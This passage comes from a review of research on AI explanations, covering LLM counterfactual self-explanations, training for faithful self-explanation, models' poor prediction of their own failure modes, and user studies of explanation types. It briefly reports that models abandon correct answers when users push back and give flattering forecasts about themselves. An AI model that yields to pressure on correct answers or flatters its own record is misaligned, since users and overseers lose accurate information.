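A counterfactual is easier to check, because it names the input on which to run the model next. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* uses a three-step procedure adapted from earlier work by Madsen and colleagues, often called the self-consistency check:

1. The model classifies a text. It labels "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" as negative.
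2. The model edits the text, changing as little as possible, so that the label should become positive. It writes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising."
3. The model classifies the edited text, without seeing the earlier exchange. If it answers "positive", the counterfactual passes.

The third step needs a fresh conversation because a model that can see its earlier label and the request to reverse it may give the opposite label only because of that request.

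The paper uses "faithfulness" to mean the share of edits that pass, but the check establishes only validity. The edit in the example reverses all three criticisms, so a pass doesn't show whether reversing one would have been enough to change the model's label. A pass also doesn't show that the original label was right. In another of the paper's examples, the model wrongly answers that "An animal is running outside" implies that a dog is chasing a ball across a field. It then gives "A cat is running outside" as the counterfactual, and this edit passes.

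### Valid or minimal, but seldom both

Judging whether an edit was larger than necessary requires knowing the smallest edit that would have worked. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, made this possible by using very simple inputs. In their income task, a model predicts from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. There are only 1,920 combinations of the two, so the researchers ran each model on all of them and mapped its entire decision boundary. They did the same for house prices and heart disease, with four features each.

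They could then measure a counterfactual's excess distance,

*d*(*x*, *x*′) − *d*(*x*, *x*\*)

where *x* is the original input, *x*′ is the model's counterfactual and *x*\* is the nearest input to which the model really does give the other label. A distance of 1 is the full span of the dataset.

Suppose the invented digit reader could write its own counterfactuals for the misread 4, which had a closure of 0.9. The statement "Had the closure been 0, the label would have been 4" would be true but nearly useless, because the label already changes at 0.5. Replacing 0 with 0.6 would describe a more modest change, but the statement would be false. Seven language models made both kinds of mistake, depending on the request.

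When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, the models usually gave a valid one but changed the input much more than necessary. Average validity was 97% on the income task. OpenAI's o3 reached 100% on all three tasks, but overshot by an average of 16% of the span for income, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one it would value above $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the dataset, with the maximum of every feature.

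When the models were asked for the smallest change that would flip their classification, average validity on the income task fell to 36%. Most edits stopped short of the decision boundary. Those that crossed it were very close to minimal, with o3 overshooting by only 1% or 2%. No model found the exact nearest counterfactual in more than 32% of cases on any task.

Of the failed edits that the researchers rechecked for one model, 91% still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prompt, so a boundary that shifts with wording doesn't explain most of them. An inability to compare distances also seems an unlikely cause, at least for o3, which picked the nearest of four candidates every time. The models didn't seem to try to predict their own behaviour. In 30 written reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the researchers found none that discussed whether the model itself would change its answer.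 The model often described the classifier as a separate system that it couldn't inspect. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

### Larger models flip more of their own labels

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas and colleagues) reports more hopeful results. It tested ten models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters on the three steps, using film reviews and sentence pairs from e-SNLI. The share of edits that flipped the label rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

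That figure is an average, and the gains were very uneven. On film reviews with the basic prompt, the Llama models flipped 3% of their labels at 1 billion parameters, 44% at 3 billion and 80% at 8 billion. The 70-billion model, more than three doublings larger, reached 82%. The smallest model rewrote about half of each review and still almost never changed its own label, so overly small edits don't explain its low rate.

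*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* also compares three prompts. The basic prompt gives the model the text and its label and asks for an edit. The second prompt keeps the original classification in the same conversation. The third asks for a rationale first, in which the model lists the words that caused the label, and then lets it change only those words. The table shows the percentage of film-review labels that the Qwen 2.5 models flipped.

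| Model size (parameters) | Basic prompt | Same conversation | Rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 64.8 | 75.4 | 80.9 |
| 14 billion | 80.9 | 85.9 | 73.9 |
| 32 billion | 92.0 | 93.5 | 82.4 |
| 72 billion | 94.0 | 84.9 | 82.9 |

Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that asking for a rationale first lowers faithfulness, which holds for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks but not in general. Across the 20 combinations of model and task, the rationale-first prompt did better than the basic one in 11, and its average flip rate was slightly higher, at 63% against 62%. It usually did worse than the prompt that kept the conversation, which averaged 65%.

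The rationale had a more consistent effect on which words the edits changed. The rationale-first edits stayed closest to the original text in 15 of the 20 combinations, and they overlapped most with the words people had marked as evidence in 15. For the larger Qwen models, asking for a rationale therefore produced explanations that a reader would probably find more convincing but that were less often true.

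### How far the two results conflict

Mayne and colleagues found that models can't write counterfactuals that are both valid and minimal, while Kalyvas and colleagues found that large models write valid ones that stay close to the original. Most of the disagreement is over what counts as minimal. Mayne and colleagues compare each edit with the smallest one that would have worked, whereas Kalyvas and colleagues measure only how much of the original text survives. A counterfactual can therefore keep most of the text and still be far from minimal. For example, if a model rewrites ten words of a 100-word review when changing a single word, the star rating, would have been enough, it has kept 90% of the text but made an edit ten times larger than necessary.

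Some of the conflict remains, because both teams asked for minimal changes. Under that instruction, Llama 3.3 70B flipped just 15% of its labels in the house-price task, while the similar Llama 3.1 70B flipped 82% of its labels on film reviews. The most likely reason is that small edits have different effects in the two tasks. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes one word but reverses its meaning, so a short edit can move a review well past the decision boundary. Floor area has no equivalent. To flip the label while staying close to 2,000 square feet, a model has to identify roughly where its own answer changes, which the models evidently fail to do.

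The trade-off also appears in the film reviews but is much milder. With the rationale-first prompt, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model kept more of each review (the closeness score rose from 0.74 to 0.90) but flipped fewer labels (82% instead of 92%).

Most of the improvement with size that Kalyvas and colleagues measured came below 27 billion parameters, the size of the smallest model Mayne and colleagues tested. This may be why Mayne and colleagues saw no clear benefit from more capable models. Very small models can't reliably reverse their own labels, but larger ones can when the text offers an obvious way to do it. Neither result suggests that any of these models can identify its own decision boundary.

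### Training models to explain themselves

Nobody can write down the correct self-explanation for a model to learn from, because the right answer depends on what that particular model responds to. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, made approximate answers by experiment. They blanked out each word of an input in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's label fell:

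influence(*w*) = *p*(*ŷ* | *x*) − *p*(*ŷ* | *x* without *w*)

Here *ŷ* is the label the model gave to the full input *x*. Three styles of explanation were based on the most influential word. For "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, the attribution explanation is the word "hate", the redaction explanation is the sentence with "hate" blanked out, and the counterfactual explanation is "I love waking up early".

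The researchers trained two older models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on one style of explanation at a time. On short social media posts, the share of the larger model's explanations that passed the self-consistency check rose from 14% to 26% for attribution, from 11% to 20% for redaction and from 30% to 60% for counterfactuals. Training on the correct labels alone mostly didn't help.

Training on one explanation style also improved the others. For example, a model trained only to name the influential word became better at blanking it out and replacing it. All three styles depend on finding that word, so training may have improved this shared skill. Gains transferred less reliably to new tasks. Training the attribution style on the posts raised scores by 7 points on sentence pairs and 4 points on news topics, but training the other two styles did not reliably help on new tasks.

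The scores are low partly because the training examples, which Doi and colleagues call "pseudo-faithful", were poor. Only 30% of the constructed attributions and 44% of the counterfactuals for the 13-billion-parameter model passed the check themselves. Evidently, most labels don't depend on a single word.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, directly rewarded a model for explaining its answers faithfully. In their example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and answers that Jordan's motive was to be helpful. With the word "secretly" inserted, the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit, so its explanation should mention "secretly". During training, the model received a reward of 1 if its explanation mentioned an inserted word that had changed its answer, or left out one that hadn't,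 and 0 otherwise. Some insertions were hints from the user, such as a remark that a teacher believes the answer is A.

The phi-CCT scores of the two 8-billion-parameter models were near zero before training and rose to 0.54 and 0.40 for random words, and 0.66 and 0.61 for hints. The improvement held on datasets the models hadn't trained on, but it barely carried over from one kind of insertion to the other. One model scored 0.18 on hints after training on random words, and the other showed no similar effect.

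A comparison with ordinary supervised training suggests that knowing and telling are separate skills. Cheah and colleagues trained the same models to answer yes or no to whether an insertion had changed their decision. They learned to do this fairly well, but their explanations still failed to mention the insertions. (The paper gives identical scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for detecting hints after this training and for disclosing them after the reward training, so one pair may be a copying error.)

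The reward depends on matching the inserted word, so an explanation that mentions the word only to dismiss it would count as disclosing it. The researchers also worked out which insertions mattered only once, before training. Because training changes the model, by the end it may have been explaining the original model's decisions rather than its own. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest recomputing the influences at each step.

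*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* offers some evidence that training a model to explain itself works better than training another model to explain it. Models trained to describe their own workings, including the effect of removing parts of the input, did so more accurately than other models trained to describe those workings.

### Can a model say in advance what it will get wrong?

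Failure-mode explanations are the type that users would benefit most from getting from the model itself, because the alternative is to collect labelled data. There is little evidence on whether models can provide them, and it is discouraging. Most of it comes from question answering and from studies in which the researchers supplied the categories. None of these studies tests whether a model can describe, unaided, the kinds of input it will mislabel in a single classification task.

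Most earlier studies ask models about one question at a time. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident about succeeding at a given task, though most did better than chance at telling which tasks they would complete. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) found that models were generally poor at predicting properties of their own responses, such as whether a question would be difficult for them, and that larger models weren't consistently better. In the simulatability study, models gave confidence ratings with their explanations, but the ratings didn't predict accuracy. The models were right 57% of the time when they rated their confidence high and 68% of the time when they rated it low, though they seldom chose "low".

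The closest study, Kim and Moon's *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), tested 33 models that answer questions about images, on tasks such as counting objects, reading text and solving visual maths problems. Before a model answered any test questions, Kim and Moon described a kind of task to it, showed it two examples and asked how many of 100 such questions it would get right.

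Most of the models overestimated their accuracy. The open models predicted 84% on average and scored 72%. Their predictions were also poor at identifying their weaknesses, which is a more serious problem for a failure-mode explanation. Given two kinds of task, a model's predictions identified the one it was worse at in 52% of cases, which is close to guessing. The average score of the other models identified it in 94% of cases, because most models do badly on the same tasks. One typical model predicted that it would score 80% on spatial relations and 82% on visual maths, but it scored 88% and 52%. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted its overall accuracy almost perfectly, but predicted that it would do worst at finding details in high-resolution images, where it scored 94%.

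Nearly all the models predicted that blur would lower their accuracy, and most overestimated the drop. But 22 of 27 predicted that they would count 21 to 50 objects about as accurately as one to three, and every open model underestimated how much its accuracy would fall. If a user asked one of these models about its failure modes, the answer would probably mention blur but not crowded scenes.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, reached a similar result with text. They asked 12 models to forecast how often they would behave in certain ways under different conditions, then measured what the models did. In one of the nine evaluations, which covered accuracy in different academic subjects, the models' forecasts had a correlation of 0.06 with their actual scores, whereas the average scores of other models had a correlation of 0.83. Another evaluation measured how often a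 model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly forecast that it would never do this in any subject.

Across all nine evaluations, the correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well (0.28). Naming the model in the question mainly made the answer more flattering. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models describe AI assistants in general, and that the largest models show no detectable improvement in self-knowledge.

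This is compatible with models' small advantage in explaining an answer they have just given. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that whatever produces a single answer is present in the network while it computes that answer, so a model might learn to report it. An error rate over thousands of inputs isn't represented in any one of these computations. This seems to limit what models can learn from training. When Kim and Moon trained three models on records of their own accuracy, the models learned roughly how good they were overall, but still picked the harder of two unfamiliar kinds of task in only 48% to 68% of cases.

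Kim and Moon found that the models' behaviour was a better signal than their stated predictions. They let each model answer five questions of each kind, without telling it whether it was right, and averaged the probability it assigned to its answers. After they removed the difficulty that all models share, this average had a correlation of 0.26 with the model's particular strengths and weaknesses, compared with 0.12 for its stated predictions. A developer without labels could use the average as a rough hint about which inputs to label first, but it is much too weak to support a claim such as "often wrong on crowded scenes", which still requires counting the errors.

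## What each type does for users in experiments

A true explanation can still be useless to its reader. To test whether an explanation helps, experimenters ask people to predict the system's next output, make their own decisions, or rate the explanations. These measures often give different results, and each result has to be interpreted in light of what people were asked to do.

### Causal and counterfactual explanations of the same outputs

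Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, compared the two types using a simulated app called SafeLimit, which predicts whether a person is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Its predictions came from the Widmark equation, a standard formula that estimates blood alcohol from how much a person drank, how long they drank for, their weight, their gender and whether their stomach was full.

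The 127 participants worked through two phases. In the first, they read the details of 40 drinkers, guessed whether the app would put each one over or under the limit, and then saw its answer. One group also read a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group read a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group read only that he was over the limit. In the second phase, everyone judged 40 new drinkers without seeing answers or explanations.

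The table gives accuracy over both phases, along with each group's total scores on two questionnaires.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group got about two more answers right out of 40 than the control group, and this was the only significant difference in accuracy. Nobody did very well, since guessing would get half of the cases right. The causal group scored between the other two and did not differ significantly from either. Warren and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small one.

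The two types differed much more in users' ratings. People were clearly more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, and trusted the app more after reading counterfactuals. Causal explanations scored lower than no explanation, but the difference was not significant.

Warren and colleagues suggest a reason for the low ratings. "Because he drank 4 units" repeats a number already on the screen, while the counterfactual adds what the app would output for the same man after 3 units. The counterfactual group therefore saw the app's outputs for two cases whenever the causal group saw its output for one. This extra data is an advantage of counterfactuals, but any gain in accuracy could come from it rather than from counterfactual reasoning.

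The kind of feature mattered more than the kind of explanation. People predicted the app's output best when they had to consider gender or stomach fullness, which have only two values, and they improved between the phases only on these features. They did worst on weight, which took 36 values in the materials, and duration, which took 60. The pattern was much the same in all three groups, so the explanations didn't cause it. Methods that search for counterfactuals usually treat a change from 75 to 80 kilograms like any other, but people may find it much easier to learn from a change from an empty stomach to a full one.

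### Predicting the app and deciding for oneself

*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) reports four experiments with SafeLimit and a fictional app called ChemSafe, which judges whether chemicals are safe to handle. ChemSafe used the drinking cases with the features renamed. Body weight, for example, became an occupational exposure limit. Both apps therefore followed the same logic, but people could apply what they already knew only to SafeLimit.

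In each experiment, people rated the helpfulness of explanations for 16 cases and then judged 16 new cases without explanations. The explanations used words like "more" and "few" instead of exact numbers. For example, a counterfactual might describe what would have happened if Zoe had drunk more units, while the matching causal explanation gave her drinking few units as the reason. Every group saw explanations, so the results only show how the two types compare.

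In the first experiment, 177 people predicted what the app would output. They rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but predicted equally well after either type. Familiarity with the topic made more difference, with 66% accuracy for drinking and 56% for chemicals.

In the second experiment, 173 people imagined that the new cases described themselves and chose whether they would be prepared to drive or to handle the chemical. A decision counted as accurate if it matched the app's answer. This time, counterfactuals led to more accurate decisions than causal explanations. Participants again tended to prefer counterfactuals, but the result narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.068).

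The advantage did not hold for every case. Counterfactuals did better on eight of the 16 and causal explanations on six. When the app's answer was good news ("under the limit" or "safe"), counterfactuals raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points. When it was bad news, causal explanations did better by about 8 points. (Both figures are the midpoints of the confidence intervals in the paper.)

Celar and Byrne think the reversal may occur because some explanations explicitly mention the bad outcome, being over the limit. Counterfactual explanations mention it when the driver is under the limit, and causal explanations mention it when the driver is over. Perhaps these explanations hold people's attention better.

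The numbers also allow a plainer reading. People had only two options, so the change in accuracy shows directly how often they chose to go ahead. Let *g* be the share of safe cases in which people chose to drive or to handle the chemical, and *b* the share of unsafe cases in which they did so. With equal numbers of both,

accuracy = (*g* + (1 − *b*)) / 2

Compared with causal explanations, counterfactuals raised *g* by about 15 points and *b* by about 8, so accuracy rose by (15 − 8) / 2, or about 3.5 points. People who had read counterfactuals were more willing to drive, even when the app would have told them not to. It is far from clear that their decisions were better overall, because wrongly deciding to drive may kill someone, while wrongly deciding not to means paying for a taxi.

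The last two experiments, with 184 and 186 people, reversed every answer and explanation, so that drinking less seemed to put a person over the limit. Accuracy still meant agreement with the app, so a lower score was better. For drinking, people agreed with the app 42% of the time when predicting its answers and 43% when making their own decisions. They also rated the drinking app's explanations as less helpful than the chemical app's. They evidently relied on their own knowledge instead. For chemicals, where they had no knowledge to rely on, agreement was 52% and 53%, close to guessing.

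Counterfactual and causal explanations didn't differ significantly on any measure when the app was wrong. This is a limited test of how people cope with errors, because an app that gets everything backwards is much easier to catch than one that is wrong in one case out of ten.

### Teaching people a classifier's mistakes

Failure-mode explanations are supposed to help with occasional errors. In *Explicit Rule Learning*, Linja (2023) taught students rules about the mistakes of a program that identifies handwritten digits. The program was a linear support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier than a neural network, and it identified 89.2% of test digits correctly.

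Linja first looked through the digits for patterns in the errors. One was that the classifier, like the invented digit reader, often mistook 4s with closed tops for 9s. For each pattern, Linja compared the classifier's outputs for 100 digits that had the feature and 100 that lacked it. The classifier labelled 78 of 100 zeros with a gap in the circle as "6", and labelled 60 of 100 zeros with a complete circle correctly. Linja kept eight of about twenty patterns as rules, taking the two with the highest rates for each of four confusions (0 as 6, 1 as 5, 3 as 2 and 4 as 9).

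Students learned a rule from a card that stated it in words, showed digits that did and didn't fit it, and gave the rates. They could also practise by predicting the classifier's output for more digits. After each prediction, they were told whether they were right and how the rule applied. The test for each confusion had 32 digits, half of which the classifier had misread. Each student in a study received every kind of training, with a different confusion for each.

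The first study used only examples of correctly read and misread digits, and its 58 students predicted the output with 51% to 56% accuracy, barely better than chance. The next three studies, with 51, 45 and 46 students, compared examples and rules.

| Training | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 73% | 74% |
| Examples only | 69% | 81% | – |
| Rule card only | – | – | 85% |
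| Practice only | 73% | 87% | 88% |
| Rule card and practice | 73% | 92% | 91% |

Some of the very large gain from 73% to 92% clearly comes from being told the rule, since a card stating the rule raised accuracy by 11 points without any practice in Study 4. But Linja never compared that card with examples alone in the same study. Untrained students scored similarly in Studies 3 and 4, so a comparison across the two studies is possible, and the card's advantage over examples might be only about 4 points.

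Practice did nearly as well as the full training, and in Study 4 the difference between them wasn't significant. But the feedback restated the rule after every answer, so students who only practised were taught it too, and the result doesn't mean that they could do without it.

The scores also depend heavily on the test. After Study 2, Linja removed digits that appeared twice and digits that could fall under more than one rule. Accuracy then rose by 8 points among students with no training, so the new test was probably easier.

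The rule about zeros shows how much this selection can matter. A student who applied it perfectly to the 200 zeros that Linja counted would predict "6" for those with a gap and "0" for the rest, and would be right in (78 + 60) / 200 = 69% of cases. Students could reach 92% with such a rule only if the test digits fitted it much better than those 200 did.

The rates on the cards would also mislead people in ordinary use. The classifier was far less accurate on both sets of zeros than its overall 89.2%, so the collection they came from probably contained unusually many errors. Linja also told the students to assume that half of all outputs were wrong. Someone who applied these expectations to the real classifier would suspect it much too often.

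### From digits to driving

Linja then tried the method on Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which relies on a neural network. The system drives a car instead of assigning one label, so it is not a classifier in the usual sense, but its users also need to anticipate its errors.

Without a car to test, Linja collected 273 statements about problems from drivers' social media posts. One rule was that the car would probably drive down the middle of a residential road without lane markings. Nobody could count how often each problem happened, so the cards showed a green, yellow or red traffic light based on a rough judgement of how common and dangerous it was.

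The 47 students learned two of four rules. They then watched 12 video clips that froze at a critical moment, and wrote down what they thought would happen next. Linja reports that scores were 30% higher with training than without. However, the clips were chosen to illustrate the rules, so the study shows that people can recognise a situation they have read about, but gives little evidence of how often the car behaves that way.

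Average trust in the car fell from 3.07 before the training to 2.87 after it and 2.70 after the test. Linja had expected trust to fall because the training showed the car failing. Lower trust could well be the right response, but the study did not measure how much trust the car deserved.

### Warnings beside the answer

Most users want the right answer, so they care about predicting a classifier only if it helps them know when to overrule it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, tested whether failure-mode explanations help with this. Its 225 participants detected fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified bird species.

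For each task, a third of the people worked alone and a third saw an AI's answers. The rest saw the same kind of answers, plus a warning such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" whenever a case belonged to a group that the AI handled badly. These groups included two similar species of woodpecker and reviews with more than three exclamation marks.

The researchers made up the AI's answers instead of using a trained model, so that they could control the errors. Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, two of the five in one weak group and one of the five in the other.

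People with the AI and its warnings did significantly better than people working alone on two tasks, by about 14 percentage points for reviews and 8 for birds. There was no difference on satellite images, which people identified correctly about 90% of the time without help. But the warnings did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any task compared with the AI's answers alone. With only 25 people in each group, a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed.

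The warnings helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw the AI's answers without a warning did worse on these birds than people with no AI, because they accepted its mistakes. The warning removed this harm. Once people knew that the AI confused the two species, they could look at the bird and decide for themselves.

It is harder to see what to look for in a fake review, but the failure-mode warnings were accurate and contained enough information to improve people's answers. A review is either genuine or fake, so when the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a warning appeared and accepted it otherwise would get 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 out of 30, or 87%. Always accepting the AI's answer would give 22, or 73%. People with warnings averaged less than 73%, and the warnings did not significantly improve their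 accuracy on the reviews that carried them.

People improved over time. In the review task, those who saw warnings started at about the same level as those who didn't, and did better only with time. People may therefore need some practice before warnings help them, which would fit the strong practice effect in Linja's studies.

Cabrera and colleagues also believe that the warnings encouraged people to rely more on the AI in cases without a warning. This is reasonable, since an AI whose errors seem confined to known groups of cases looks safer elsewhere, but the evidence is fairly weak. People with warnings did better on the ordinary cases than people working alone. So did people who saw only the AI's answers, and the paper reports no significant difference between the two groups that had the AI's help.

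### Lessons on when to rely on the AI

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tested failure-mode explanations with real neural networks. Their system, IntegrAI, looks for groups of cases in which people wrongly rely on the AI or wrongly ignore it. A language model then describes each group to produce a rule, such as ignoring the AI on uncongested highways at night.

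An earlier study by some of the same researchers supports giving people the descriptions. Participants in that study wrote their own descriptions of where an AI did well or badly. Only half got it right, and those who did performed significantly better.

People learn the rules in short lessons before they start the task. In each lesson, they answer an example, find out whether they and the AI were right, and then read the description, the advice and the accuracy figures for the whole group. At the end they repeat any lessons they got wrong.

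The main task was to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. People could see an object-detection neural network's answer, its confidence, and a box around the supposed light. Each condition had about 50 people, who each judged 20 photographs.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| Person alone | 78.5% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% |
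| Person with AI, after lessons and with advice during the task | 79.9% |
| Person with AI and advice during the task, no lessons | 81.4% |
| Person with AI, after simplified lessons | 80.4% |

The lessons raised people's accuracy with the AI by 5.4 points, the only significant improvement. After the lessons, people also took 5.9 seconds per photograph instead of 7.8.

Adding advice during the task seemed to undo much of the benefit. People who had taken the lessons chose to use the AI's answer for about 26% of photographs without the advice and 67% with it. Their accuracy with the advice was close to that of the AI alone.

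The experiment is inconclusive about how much the descriptions themselves contributed. The simplified lessons left out the descriptions and the advice, and used groups found by Domino. Accuracy after these lessons was still 80.4%, only 2.2 points below the full lessons, and that gap is about the size of its standard error. Mozannar and colleagues point out that the simplified lessons brought no significant improvement over untrained work with the AI, and conclude that familiarity with the task can't explain the full benefit. But the direct comparison between the two kinds of lesson is more relevant to what the descriptions added.

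However, the untrained group already knew something about the AI's weaknesses, because everyone had read a card listing its accuracy on different kinds of photograph. The lessons had to improve on that. The card gave an accuracy of 62% for photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86% for photographs with none, but these figures were nearly impossible to use because someone trying to work out whether there is a traffic light can't tell which one applies. A warning about closed-top 4s has the same drawback. A description such as "highway at night" is more helpful because people can check it without knowing the answer.

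The lessons made no difference on a second task, in which people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. People scored 52.8% alone, 75.0% with the AI and 74.4% with the AI after lessons. With the AI and advice during the task but no lessons, they scored 69.8%, a drop that was not significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.10). Mozannar and colleagues think the lessons helped little because the AI was so much better than the people, and because its one-sentence explanations often included expressions of uncertainty.

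### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Users' ratings did not reliably reflect how much each type of explanation helped them. They rated counterfactuals much higher than causal explanations, but Warren and colleagues found no reliable difference in accuracy between the two, and neither did Celar and Byrne in their first experiment. In Cabrera and colleagues' study, failure-mode warnings stopped the AI from misleading people about woodpeckers but had no significant effect on how helpful or trustworthy people found it. Linja's students became better at predicting what the car would do and trusted it less.

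Warren and colleagues describe an older study in which people used an app that recommended insulin doses. Some users received rules that contrasted the app's advice with an alternative. These users reported understanding the app better than users without explanations did, but they were no better at predicting its advice and tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

There are plausible reasons why ratings and performance diverge. A counterfactual gives the reader a new fact, which feels informative whether or not it helps with the next case. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, and a fluent explanation can easily add to that. A failure-mode explanation tells users where a product fails, and they may use that information without liking the product any better.

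In the SafeLimit study, counterfactuals helped people predict the app's output slightly better than no explanation did. People did not rate counterfactuals significantly higher than no explanation, so they showed no clear excess of trust compared with the control group. The mismatch between ratings and accuracy appears in the comparison with causal explanations, which people disliked more than their accuracy with them would justify.

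Ratings remain common, in studies such as the loan experiments on semifactuals, because they are easy to collect. For counterfactuals, Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers in which only 21% tested with users, and about 7% tested the specific property the method was meant to provide. Much of the work on making counterfactuals closer, sparser or more plausible therefore rests on researchers' intuition about what people need.

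### Why the scores cannot be ranked

As the table shows, the 92% from the rule cards and the 63.6% from the counterfactuals come from different tasks, so comparing them doesn't establish that failure-mode explanations work better.

| Task | Source of the answers | What people had to do | How often the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink-driving app, predictions | Formula | Match the app | Never |
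| Driving and chemicals, own decisions | Formula, with features renamed for chemicals | Match the app | Never in one experiment, always in another |
| Handwritten digits | Linear classifier | Match the classifier | Half of the test cases |
| Self-driving videos | Neural network | Predict the car | Clips chosen to illustrate the rules |
| Reviews, satellite images and birds | Answers made up by the researchers | Be right | 27% of cases |
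| Traffic lights | Neural network | Be right | 21% of cases |

Baseline scores also differed. People without an explanation scored 59% on the drink-driving app, while untrained students scored 73% on the digits in Study 3, presumably because anyone can see that a 4 with a closed top looks like a 9. One way to allow for these differences is to divide each gain by the room for improvement, as in the simulatability studies of language models. This gives 11% for counterfactuals about drinking, 24% for the traffic-light lessons and 70% for rule cards with practice.

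This correction doesn't make the scores comparable, because the test cases were not equally suited to the explanations. Linja chose digits that each fell clearly under one rule. Warren and colleagues chose drinkers for whom changing a single feature would flip the answer, and few people could work out such cases in their heads even if they understood every explanation. Different test cases could have produced a much smaller gain for the digits or a larger one for the app.

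Each study also used a task that suited the explanation it was testing. In the first study, SafeLimit never made a mistake by its own formula, so there were no errors for a failure-mode explanation to describe. In the digit task, half of the outputs were wrong, so students who knew the errors had a large advantage. The explanations were not pure examples of their types, since the rule cards included contrasting digits that the classifier labelled differently, much like the examples that accompany a counterfactual.

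None of the experiments that compared causal with counterfactual explanations used a neural network. They used a formula, so the experimenters could be sure that every explanation was true, and people already know that drinking more alcohol makes them more likely to be over the limit. The results therefore show how people use accurate explanations of a system that behaves roughly as they expect. A deep image classifier may depend on a background or texture that people would not expect, and its explanations may be false. Counterfactuals could be more valuable there, because people have less knowledge of their own to rely on, or more harmful, because people trust them more than causal explanations whether or not they are correct.

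A fair comparison would give causal, counterfactual and failure-mode explanations of the same classifier to similar groups of people. None of these five studies did this. The comparison would also need test cases from ordinary use, with errors at their usual rate, and separate records of how often people accepted wrong outputs and how often they rejected right ones. Overall accuracy can rise while the more dangerous mistake becomes more common, as happened when people decided whether to drive.

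## Which type serves appeal, recourse, oversight or repair

Outside experiments, people want explanations for different reasons. A rejected loan applicant may want to contest the decision (appeal) or find out how to get a different one (recourse). A radiologist who uses a classifier to help read X-rays has to decide when to overrule it (oversight), and its developer has to fix it (repair). An explanation that is very useful for one of these tasks can be nearly useless for another.

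| Task | Most useful type | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | Causal | It names a factor to check or challenge |
| Recourse | Counterfactual | It gives a change that would have altered the label |
| Oversight | Failure-mode | It describes cases that deserve a second look |
| Repair | Failure-mode, then a tested causal explanation | It locates the errors, then shows what to fix |

Ratings of loan explanations suggested that semifactuals mostly suit people who already have the outcome they want. This section matches explanation types to uses based on what each type contains. None of the user experiments with drinking apps, digits or traffic lights tested these matches directly.

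### What product designers reported

For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM about what the users of their AI products wanted to understand. Before the interviews, they matched explanation methods to users' questions, much as earlier lists had: influential features only to "why", and counterfactuals also to "why not" and how to get a different prediction. They added "how to still be this", a question that semifactuals can answer and that the earlier lists lacked.

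A product that shows only influential features does not explain why the model didn't give a different result. Many products offered even less, since only 37.5% explained individual decisions, while 68.8% described their data or algorithm in general terms.

The practitioners linked explanations to what users would do next. One worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. Its users needed to know the reason for a delay because they could do nothing about the weather but might fix a smaller problem with a phone call. Unlike a typical loan applicant, these users already knew which causes they could influence, so a causal explanation was enough for recourse.

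For oversight, the practitioners described a need for information about errors. One working on medical imaging wanted to tell users "hey, we know this fails in this way", so they would trust the system to the right degree. Users of a sales inventory tool wanted to focus on cases where its predictions were likely to be wrong. A designer of a clinical tool said doctors disliked explanations that amounted to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it".

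These are designers' accounts of their users, all from one company. They are good evidence that people need explanations for different tasks, but they don't show which explanations work.

### A refused loan

Suppose a lender scores applicants on income, debt and open credit cards, and approves anyone who reaches 60 points. Applicants get one point for every $2,000 they earn. The debt score starts at 40 and falls by one for every $1,000 owed, and the card score starts at 30 and falls by four for each card. An applicant who earns $44,000, owes $20,000 and has five cards gets 52 points, so the lender refuses her.

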